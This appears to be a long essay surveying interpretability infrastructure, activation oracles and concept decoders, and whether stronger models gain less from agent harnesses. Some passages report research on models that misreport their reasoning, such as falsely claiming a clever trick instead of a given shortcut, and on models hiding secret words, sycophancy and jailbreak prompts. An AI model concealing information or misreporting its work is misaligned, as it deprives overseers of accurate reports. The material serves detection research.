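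Libraries also break when someone else changes the software they depend on. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that a Hugging Face update changed how Llama and Qwen layers return their values. Many interpretability experiments kept running and silently gave wrong results. nnterp, which adds a uniform set of names to NNsight, caught the change on the first day because it tests every model when loading it. An agent that wrote its own code for each experiment could easily have missed the change.

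Tools that depend on one method have changed more. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that untangle a network's activity into features. Best practice for training them changed so quickly that version 6 of SAELens removed many old options and made other changes that broke users' code. It also made the training code usable for other kinds of network, such as vision models. If Cammarata is right about the untangling step, though, maintaining SAELens won't keep it in demand.

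CircuitKIT gathers thirteen algorithms for finding circuits and puts their results in a common format. Researchers can run six kinds of check on any circuit, or use it in seven ways, for example to decide which parts of a model to remove. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the algorithms on several families of models and the other seven only on GPT-2. All thirteen run on TransformerLens, a library begun in 2022, before some of these algorithms existed. But CircuitKIT builds on the 2.x series, and three months after the release of version 3, its makers were still planning to support it.

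Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, has changed its purpose as well as its code. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, by its creator Johnny Lin (2025), describes how it started in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It soon added a role-playing game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's, but the game addressed only one narrow research question, and Lin closed it in early 2024. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now lists tools for eight kinds of analysis, including circuit tracing and a method that translates internal activity into plain English. The site hosts more than five terabytes of data on about 40 models, including GPT-2 small and one of the sparse models from the quotation-mark study.

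In August 2026 Lin also released the engine that now runs those models, which the team had built from scratch. It gives access to 34 standard points inside a network of any architecture. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports that checking the engine's outputs against those of other engines exposed errors in several of the others.

Code and methods were replaced quickly in all these projects, while some of the interfaces and collected data lasted. Shared infrastructure lasted only where somebody kept repairing it, so these projects don't show that it outlasts models without maintenance. TransformerLens got a new lead maintainer in February 2026 when the previous one had to step back, and the release might have stalled if nobody had volunteered.

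AI is also making the code cheaper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, say that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt, but that the results are hard to find and poorly organised. If so, the team with one year should not spend it writing functions that an agent could write in an afternoon. Its shared service would be more useful if it provided what an agent can't easily make alone: access to large models, outputs checked against other implementations, and a common record of experiments. Very little of this has to be designed for agents, which fits Goodfire's advice. NNsight and interp-engine serve human researchers, and their developers made them usable by agents mainly by adding documentation.

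### Fifty years of protein structures

The best-known precedent for data that outlasted the methods built on it is the Protein Data Bank, which stores the structures of proteins. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre in Britain set it up in 1971 with seven structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and experimenters can work out the positions of its atoms, most often by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein.

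Biologists also wanted to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, without doing the experiment. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but have not published. Entrants submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures.

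DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which means its predictions were about as close to the experimental structures as experiments often are to each other. DeepMind said it trained the system on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and on large databases of protein sequences with unknown structures.

Many prediction methods came and went in the meantime. Around a hundred research groups entered the 2020 contest alone, and the leading approach changed several times. Some early methods tried to fit a new sequence onto a known shape, and others pieced a structure together from short fragments of known ones. Later methods looked for pairs of amino acids that tend to mutate together, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. Neural networks then became much better at predicting these contacts. The first AlphaFold won in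 2018 by predicting distances between amino acids, and DeepMind had replaced its design by the next contest.

Almost all of these approaches used the same archive, for fragments, for training or at least for testing. The archive's software was less durable than its structures. In 2014 its operators replaced a file format designed in the days of punched cards with a new standard, but kept the structures.

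This history supports both sides of the argument. The methods developed much as Sutton would have expected, although AlphaFold 2 still contained a good deal of knowledge about proteins. The data kept its value through every change of method, and CASP gave researchers a reliable way to tell which changes were improvements. But the archive took almost fifty years to reach that size, and the people who contributed to it were mostly trying to understand particular proteins. They did not have to guess what a neural network would need, and a team with one year can't count on the same luck.

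### Which of the same conditions interpretability meets

Protein structures stayed useful partly because they record something physical. Some proteins are flexible and experimenters make mistakes, but a protein's shape does not depend on the theory used to predict it. Labels based on a theory are less likely to stay useful. Later language models, for example, did not need the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences marked up with their grammar.

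Some interpretability data is of the more durable sort. When a researcher ablates a set of components on given inputs, the change in the output is a fact about that network, and anyone with the weights can check it far more easily than a biologist can repeat an X-ray experiment. Saying that a component "detects quotation marks" is an interpretation of such facts. Researchers also know the intended mechanism in networks with planted circuits, but they have no such independent record for natural networks. A shared archive would therefore be safer if it kept the inputs, the exact ablation and the measured result alongside any label.

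The question in CASP also stayed the same for decades, namely where a protein's atoms are, given its sequence, whereas interpretability researchers have kept changing their questions. Neuronpedia's collections went from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features and then to whole circuits and plain-language translations, and an answer in one form may be of little use to someone who needs another. Questions about behaviour, such as which change to a network's activity will stop it from giving a particular answer, seem more stable.

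Even with better questions, another difference would remain. Biologists in 2020 still cared about the proteins studied in 1971, but few people care about GPT-2 for its own sake. Circuits from old models can still help to test methods, but future researchers may not learn much from them about the networks they most need to understand.

Blind testing would be the easiest of CASP's features to copy. CASP predictors could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. Agents may remember published circuits, which is why Khan and colleagues left two networks out of their study. According to Seth and colleagues, the existing benchmarks MIB and InterpBench rely on fixed datasets, which become less trustworthy as their contents spread into models' training data. But interpretability researchers can make new test networks, which is much easier than waiting for laboratories to solve new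 protein structures. They could plant new circuits for each round, keep them secret until every agent had submitted its answers, and then publish them.

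## A third view: train AI interpreters and prepare only the task

The organisers of CASP decide what entrants have to predict and how to score it, and leave the method to them. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce wants to do something similar for interpretability, with AI systems trained for the purpose as the entrants. He made the case in December 2025 in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, writing that this approach "feels most aligned with the bitter lesson". He proposes three steps:

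1. Choose a task that an AI system can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure. It might have to predict the result of an intervention, or find the neurons that turn a behaviour on or off.
2. Train an AI assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either by passing its information through a channel they can read or by rewarding it for good explanations.

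Researchers don't have to decide in advance how an investigation should go, and they can improve the assistant by adding data and computation. Steinhardt thinks this approach would satisfy both ambitious and pragmatic researchers. The assistant has to understand the network as fully as it can, while people ask it practical questions whose answers they can often check. But people will share the assistant's understanding only to the extent that the third step works.

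### Predictive Concept Decoders

Steinhardt's example is a system that he and his colleagues built to explain Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe its two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which work as follows:

1. Llama reads a text. The encoder takes its activations, the numbers that make up its internal activity, from one middle layer.
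2. At each token (a word or part of a word), the encoder compares the activations with 32,768 directions it has learned, called concepts, and keeps the 16 that score highest.
3. The decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, receives this short list and a question about Llama, and answers it.

The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into $a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b)$. The expression in brackets scores every concept, TopK sets all but the highest scores to zero, and $W_{emb}$ converts the result into a vector that the decoder can use. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that would help answer many questions. Because the decoder works from these concepts instead of the original activations, people can trace its answers to a list they can inspect.

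The first stage of training uses ordinary web text. The researchers cut each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder passes on concepts from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

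They then tested the decoder on behaviour it had not trained on. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. When the prompt disguised a harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method, including asking Llama. With a jailbreak that split the request between three speakers, removing the short list more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

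In another test, Llama had to name large prime numbers, and the prompt gave it each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama tended to claim afterwards that it had used a clever trick. The decoder was much more likely than Llama to reveal the shortcut, but it again did best without the short list. LatentQA, an earlier kind of system that reads activations with no such list, was a close second.

The list of concepts gives people some way to check surprising answers. Llama often gets decimal comparisons wrong, for example judging 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90%. In earlier research, suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, which supports the decoder's explanation. The evidence is weaker for another of its explanations, that Llama refuses harmful requests because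 of legal liability. A supporting concept was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts.

Performance on these tests generally improved with more training, as Steinhardt would hope. But the concepts stopped getting much easier to interpret somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens, very little text by the standards of language models. With enough data, ordinary sparse autoencoders that could use 50 concepts at a time did better. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text is too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning from it. If so, people will have to find a better task before extra computation helps.

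### How well activation oracles generalise

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, trained further to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. It doesn't need the short list. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after a given point. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

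The oracles could then do tasks they hadn't been trained to do. One test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Given these models' activations, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. Adding more varied training data usually helped, and Steinhardt's approach depends on that pattern.

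Activation oracles did much worse on ordinary models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) describe the method's promise as "interpretability via the bitter lesson", but found almost half of the answers too vague to be useful and others plainly wrong. For example, while a model was calculating the number of ways to arrange some plates, the oracle answered that the model was thinking about the letters in "BANANA".

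An oracle can also appear to read a model's thoughts when it has only reconstructed the nearby text. To test for this, the researchers gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, then showed the oracle activations from identical words in both cases. If the oracle had detected the model's confusion, its answers should have differed. In 53 of 54 cases, it gave the same answer about whether information was missing. The oracle did better with a concept that researchers had added faintly to the activations, which it could detect before the concept showed in the model's writing.

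Some of the apparent failures may come from poor scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original oracle could detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its accuracy was no better than chance because it nearly always answered "no". But it leaned more towards "yes" in the sycophantic cases, scoring 0.83 on a measure of this (AUC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Poor scoring may not explain the whole discrepancy, since Jakkli and colleagues also used AUC in their own sycophancy test and got 0.60 at best.

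Oracles also give no indication of how sure they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one, but that works only when the person asking already has a good idea of what the answer might be.

### Rewarding any method that helps on new tasks

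A related proposal would let an AI agent invent interpretability methods and reward it for how much they help on tasks it has not seen. The reward is:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[R_t\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim t}\left[I(x, t, v_{I,M})\right]\right)\right]$$

$M$ is the network under study and $I$ is the method. Before anyone sets a task, the method produces a representation of the network, $v_{I,M}$, which might be a set of circuits or a dictionary of features. The method then uses that representation on examples $x$ of a task $t$. $R_t$ is the method's average score on task $t$, and $R$ is its average score over the whole range of tasks $T$.

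A second agent attempts the held-out tasks both with and without the method. The reward goes up if the method improves the agent's results or reduces the computation it needs, so a method that suits only one task earns little reward. Suitable tasks have answers that take a lot of work to predict from behaviour alone but can be checked, such as which of several training examples would improve a model most, or how widely a jailbreak will work. The proposal's author guesses that about 25 tasks would be enough, and rules out AI judges because the first agent could learn to exploit their biases.

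### The task still needs people

In all these cases, people choose the task, the data and the form of the output. Bauer and colleagues raised their oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, and the largest gain came from rewriting its training questions. The answers to many of the old questions probably weren't in the activations, so those questions may have taught the oracle to guess. For the new set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations.

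Humans designed this carefully, but the design gave the oracle no instructions for reading activations, so it is closer to the rules of a game than to advice on how to play.

It is hard to choose a task that requires understanding. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of odd behaviour from ordinary models and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

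The researchers then asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Giving it an activation oracle or either of two other tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. But models trained to make these predictions about themselves improved substantially, even on prompts from a new source.

That is good evidence for training directly on a task, but not for the idea that success requires knowing a network's internals. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. Models trained on the same data about a different model also did as well as models trained on data about themselves. Judged by Steinhardt's first step, this was the wrong task for learning about internals, though it looked like a natural choice.

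A good task can also become a poor guide to an interpreter's quality after enough training. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, train one model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that every ability measured improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reward kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a passage was written.

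The researchers tried adding a reward for true statements. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they added it only for a short final phase.

Huang and colleagues suggest training an agent to ablate neurons that produce a given behaviour, rewarding it for changing that behaviour and penalising it for changing others. The team with one year could put two of its candidates to new use here, since its ablation function and evaluator would supply much of what this training needs. The team's fixed routine for finding circuits would have no role.

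### Interpreters tied to one model

A trained interpreter can go out of date as quickly as a harness. An activation oracle is usually a modified copy of the model it reads, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) notes that tools built on one model's activations do not work directly on its successor. The paper proposes learning a translation between two models' activations, which let researchers move a hallucination detector from one model to another. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single decoder that can read several models, but it needs a new adapter for each model and each layer within it. Decoding generally works somewhat better when a model reads its own activations.

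Retraining may be simpler. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the activation-oracle recipe unchanged to another model, and the new oracle scored 84–92% on three kinds of yes-or-no question it had not been trained on. Only the old oracle's data and training code were useful for this, not its weights.

Retraining could fail when it matters most, because an interpreter made from a copy of a model may inherit the model's tendency to hide information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports experiments on models that had learned to hide one of five words. Oracles trained on a model that hid a word became worse at naming that word, though they still read other words well. The hidden word was still detectable inside the oracle, but the oracle did not report it. Oracles trained on the original model, before it learned to hide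 anything, did much better. This is a reason to train some interpreters early and keep them.

Tests for interpreters can go out of date too. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of activations reveal information that Qwen3-8B encodes but cannot report, such as a writer's native language. Opus 4.8 can often report the same information from the text alone, so tests on Opus 4.8 would need to be harder.

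### Predictions that may not explain anything

An interpreter's answers can be useful for prediction even when most of its claims are false or unsupported. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied four natural language autoencoders released by Anthropic. Another model, given only the autoencoders' descriptions, could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support over three quarters of the claims in those descriptions. For example, one autoencoder correctly conveyed that a text was about a performer's real name but invented several names.

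A claim the text doesn't support might still be true of the network's internal state, so these figures don't directly measure errors about the network. In the researchers' training runs, though, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A different training objective slowed this increase while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as the standard of success. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a postcode can identify a street without describing what it looks like.

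A commenter raised a similar problem with the held-out-task proposal. The method's representation of a network might help with every task and still make no sense to a person, so the research the agent had automated might not be interpretability. The proposal's author agreed that it might not be interpretability in the current sense, but kept the word for two reasons. The method must analyse the network's weights, and another model must be able to use the representation without having been trained on it.

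This reply explains why the result could be useful to another AI system, but people might still not understand it. The author gave a 5% chance to a full, readable account of the network and a 25% chance to a collection of specialised tools that offer people no systematic insight.

In his third step, Steinhardt addresses this problem by proposing to reward an assistant for how well people perform with its help. Training would require far more feedback than people could give, so he suggests using another language model in their place. The assistant could then earn a high reward for explanations that help the language model but not people.

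## Do stronger models gain less from harnesses?

Premise 3 of the bitter-lesson objection is that stronger models organise the work at least as well by themselves. If Brown is right that harnesses are a crutch, they should add less as models improve. The best evidence comes from programming and machine-learning engineering, where hidden tests or competition scores show whether an agent succeeded.

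### One long session against four harnesses

In machine-learning engineering, an agent gets a dataset and has to train a model that predicts well on unseen examples. Developers have built elaborate harnesses for this, which prompt a language model for code, run it, and select which attempt to improve next. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested which parts of these harnesses still help. Earlier results could not answer this, because research groups had used different models and hardware, and harnesses had improved at the same time as models. This study held the model, time and hardware fixed and changed one feature at a time. Most of its experiments ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle. The main measure was the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's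 entry would have earned a medal.

The first experiment changed only the model's access to its working environment. In the chat version, the model read a description of the data and wrote a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error message. In the other version, the same model worked inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, where it could open files, run code and debug. The model had six hours in each version. Direct access to files and code execution made more difference than anything else in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved greatly, and even the weaker Gemma 4 did better.

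The researchers then chained such sessions together for 24 hours and compared four rules for choosing what to work on next: continuing from the latest solution, continuing from the best one, following a formula that balances promising solutions against neglected ones, or starting over. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest average difference was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, and its confidence interval included zero.

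Next they removed the search program and called the new version Malena. A single session lasted the whole 24 hours, and the harness did little more than tell the model to continue whenever it stopped. The model also had tools for submitting entries, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. Malena won medals significantly more often than any of the four search rules, although its average percentile was not significantly higher than two of theirs.

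Finally, they added teamwork on 14 competitions. An agent could submit many entries, and the one that scored best in the agent's own validation counted. The last column shows what the medal rate would have been if the entry that was actually best had always counted.

| Version | Medal rate | Medal rate with the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| One plain session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Plain session that delegates to subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
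| Three independent sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of the additions produced a significant gain. The confidence intervals for the plain session and for delegation overlap, so delegation may have done no harm. Exchanging messages probably did some harm. The agents that exchanged messages produced medal-winning entries fairly often, but they frequently scored a different entry higher in their own validation. The three sessions also had to share one machine.

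To check whether these results held beyond their own simplified features, Brilliantov and colleagues ran four published harnesses on 30 competitions. With GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best of the four harnesses in 47.1%. No harness did significantly better than the plain session with any of the stronger models. The smallest model, Gemma 4 31B, had a higher average medal rate in a harness called MLEvolve than in the plain session, though the confidence intervals overlapped. They also tried two of the harnesses on 40 scientific research tasks, and neither clearly beat the plain session.

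Judging from the logs, the harnesses seem to have added so little because the agent in the plain session searched without being told how. It built one general pipeline, tested changes to the code, and reused trained models and data-processing code from earlier attempts. It kept trying unusual techniques, and towards the end it concentrated on combining its best models.

A harness could still save money. The plain session re-sent its growing history to the model at every turn, which brought the modelled token cost to $12.12 a run, compared with $1.95 for a harness called AiScientist. But a day of GPU time cost more than either, at $24 to $85.

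This is strong evidence for premise 3, but the conditions were favourable. The agents could score every attempt on data they had set aside, and interpretability researchers rarely have such a convenient measure. The competitions are also public, so models may have seen solutions in training, although the researchers checked for this. The researchers may also have tuned their own session more carefully than the four rivals, even though they fixed several bugs in those.

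Some small models can barely work without a good harness. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness they built for models small enough to run on a laptop. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in their harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, the model had at least 90 minutes per task but stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, often without writing the required file. When the model tries to finish, Mingbird checks the files and prevents it from stopping if something is missing. Turning off five of the six interventions at this stage lowered scores by 0.152 on tasks not used in designing the harness. Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference.

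### How much of the narrowing is a ceiling effect

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in Python projects. An agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems, depending on the harness. With the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%.

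The spread therefore fell from 20 points to 4.4, but some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that already solves 73% of the problems has less room to improve. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of failures that the best harness removes, compared with the worst:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}{100 - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

The best harness removed about 30% of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 out of 66.4 points) and about 16% for the Opus models (4.4 out of 26.8). If it had still removed 30% for the Opus models, their spread would have been about 8 points. On this measure, the ceiling explains roughly three quarters of the narrowing, and the rest suggests that the harness did matter less.

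But neither range is a clean comparison. The lowest Opus score comes from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. On Opus 4.5 alone, OpenHands, a full-featured harness, scored just 0.8 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code. The Sonnet range depends heavily on one entry labelled June 2024, which probably used an older version of the model. The other five harnesses scored between 49.0% and 53.6%.

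*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses with mini-SWE-agent on the same benchmark, using the same model for both sides of each comparison. The table gives the gain in percentage points, followed by the share of failures removed, calculated as above.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | |
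| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | |
| Shell and editing tools | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |

The share of failures that SWE-agent and OpenHands removed fell by almost half from one model to the next, which a ceiling effect does not explain. The third harness, which mainly supplies tools, removed nearly the same share with both Sonnet models and only slightly less with Opus 4, so most of its apparent decline was a ceiling effect.

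Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. They compared mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line, with OpenCode. On 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, OpenCode's advantage shrank fairly smoothly as the Qwen models got stronger, from 6 points for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest.

The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and raised the score of the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only from 33.7% to 34.3%. The researchers suggest that the weakest models could not use a complex harness and the strongest did not need it. V4-Pro still failed two thirds of the problems, so a ceiling effect probably doesn't explain its small gain. The samples are small, though, and a difference of 2.67 points is only eight problems.

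OpenCode was the complex harness here, but Brilliantov and colleagues ran their plain session inside it. Their results therefore show that a strong model may not need a search program or a team on top of a good coding agent, but not that it could do without the coding agent.

### Tasks on which strong models gain more

The pattern reversed on less familiar tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program and must write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. Only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues found something similar on GitTaskBench, where agents must work out how to use an existing code repository for a practical task. They suggest that developers may have trained models on problems like those in SWE-bench, which would leave less for a harness to add. Developers have probably trained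 models much less on finding circuits, so ProgramBench may be a better guide than SWE-bench for interpretability.

Harnesses still make a large difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks through a command line. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4% depending on the harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. By the same calculation as before, switching from the worst harness to the best removed 44% of failures for Claude and 51% for Gemini, more than in any of the SWE-bench comparisons. Each model scored lowest with its own developer's harness, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini.

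These scores come from a public leaderboard, where entrants choose their own prompts and can use different amounts of computation. Opus 4.6 read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt in Meta-Harness, the highest-scoring of its harnesses, and 79,000 in Terminus 2, which scored 62.9%. Some of Meta-Harness's advantage may come from the extra computation, although a model can't use more computation unless its harness allows it.

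Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested premise 3 more directly. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then ran five models in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** a single agent alternates between thinking and acting.
- **Planner, actor and rater:** one role divides up the task, another carries it out, and a third reviews progress.
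- **Planner then executor:** the model writes a plan without using any tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points more in a structured scaffold than in ReAct, the largest difference for any model. That figure excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled, mostly in the structured scaffolds, and the difference is 14 points if they count as failures. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points, and on the easier questions the scores of the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, varied most.

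Two features of the experiment make the 28 points hard to interpret. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the difference may partly reflect the tools. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money. Brown claimed that training models to reason made scaffolds unnecessary. With reasoning off, a separate planning step may replace some of the reasoning that Opus 4.7 would normally do. Hu and colleagues also turned reasoning off, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues used the maximum setting almost throughout. These different settings could explain much of the disagreement between the studies, but nobody has yet run the comparison needed to test this.

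### What developers removed after an upgrade

An engineering post from Anthropic describes a harness for building complete applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early when it thought it was running out of context, the text a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says had become "dead weight". The harness also made the agent work in sprints, building one feature at a time. After Opus 4.6 was released, the engineer removed the sprints too, and the new model worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

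Two other parts stayed in the harness after the upgrade. A planner turned a short request into a full specification, and without it the agent built a less ambitious application. An evaluator clicked through the finished application to look for faults, and in a music program it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still found real faults in harder ones. The post concludes that the range of useful harnesses changes as models improve but does not shrink.

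This is one engineer's judgement, based on a few applications. The engineer first cut the harness back drastically, but could not match the original's performance or work out which of the missing parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

Harness components built for a weaker model can become harmful, not just useless, when a stronger model replaces it. One developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues cited Sutton's essay and said that mechanisms that had supported a weaker model became "shackles" for a stronger one. Another said that a model update could make a whole system better or worse even when the team had changed nothing. A third had to keep changing which model handled which task, because an updated general model would overtake a specialised one within days. These accounts support premise 4, although they are recollections without measurements.

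Mathematicians have had a similar experience. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a harness that organises agents like a research group. In July 2026, its worker agents spent around ten minutes on each small step, and a stronger model advised them every hour or two. By September, the developers had rebuilt it as Pharos for GPT-6 Astra. They removed the adviser and gave each worker harder problems that took one to two hours, but kept the separate verifier and the shared record of proved facts.

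Pharos then found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry, in about 20 hours without human help. Experts had failed to get a solution from GPT-6 Astra through its ordinary web interface, even with a lot of guidance. The comparison is uneven because Pharos ran seven workers for most of a day. The result shows that organised effort can still get more out of a very strong model, but not how much Pharos's particular way of organising the work contributed.

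### What a harness can compute that its model cannot

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* proves the theoretical limit mentioned earlier on what a model can do without a harness. The proof concerns the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route from a starting point $s$ to a target $t$. The input is a table $A$ in which $A_{uv} = 1$ if a link leads from point $u$ to point $v$.

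Suppose that the model can only look up single entries in the table. A harness can then solve the whole problem as follows:

1. It makes a list of points it has reached, which at first contains only $s$.
2. It takes a point from the list and asks the model which links lead out of it.
3. It adds any new points to the list and repeats step 2 until it reaches $t$ or runs out of points.

For a network of $N$ points, this takes at most $N^2$ questions. Each question is trivial for the model, and the harness combines the answers.

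Now suppose the model has to answer the original question by itself. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so unless it writes out its reasoning, it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however large the network is. Under standard assumptions, everything it can then compute belongs to a class of problems called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Route finding is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$. Most complexity theorists believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not contain all of $\mathsf{NL}$. If they are right, no such transformer can find routes correctly in every network.

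A short written chain of reasoning doesn't take the combined system beyond $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If the chain's length grows only logarithmically with the input size $n$, there are at most $|\Sigma|^{c \log n}$ possible chains, where $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols and $c$ is a constant. That number grows only polynomially with $n$, so a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit could check all the chains at once.

The proof does not cover models that reason at length, as current ones do. In an experiment on 20-step arithmetic problems, a model trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than in a harness, while one trained to write out 19 or 20 steps did equally well with or without it. In another experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 43.6% of competition mathematics problems in a harness that called it 85 times. After training on transcripts of those runs, the same model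 levelled off near 36% without the harness, though a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

The theory is therefore compatible with premise 3. But another result suggests that stronger models need bigger harnesses. A 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically for olympiad proofs got no clear gain from the same kind of harness with up to seven calls, though it gained from one with many more.

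In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) expects the line between model and harness to disappear. In the older sense, a language model is any probabilistic function from text to text, so a neural network combined with a program that calls it repeatedly also counts. Zhang thinks that people greatly underuse today's networks, and that the language models of the near future will be what we now call scaffolds. His own example, the recursive language model, lets a network call itself from within a programming environment so it can process far more text than fits in its context.

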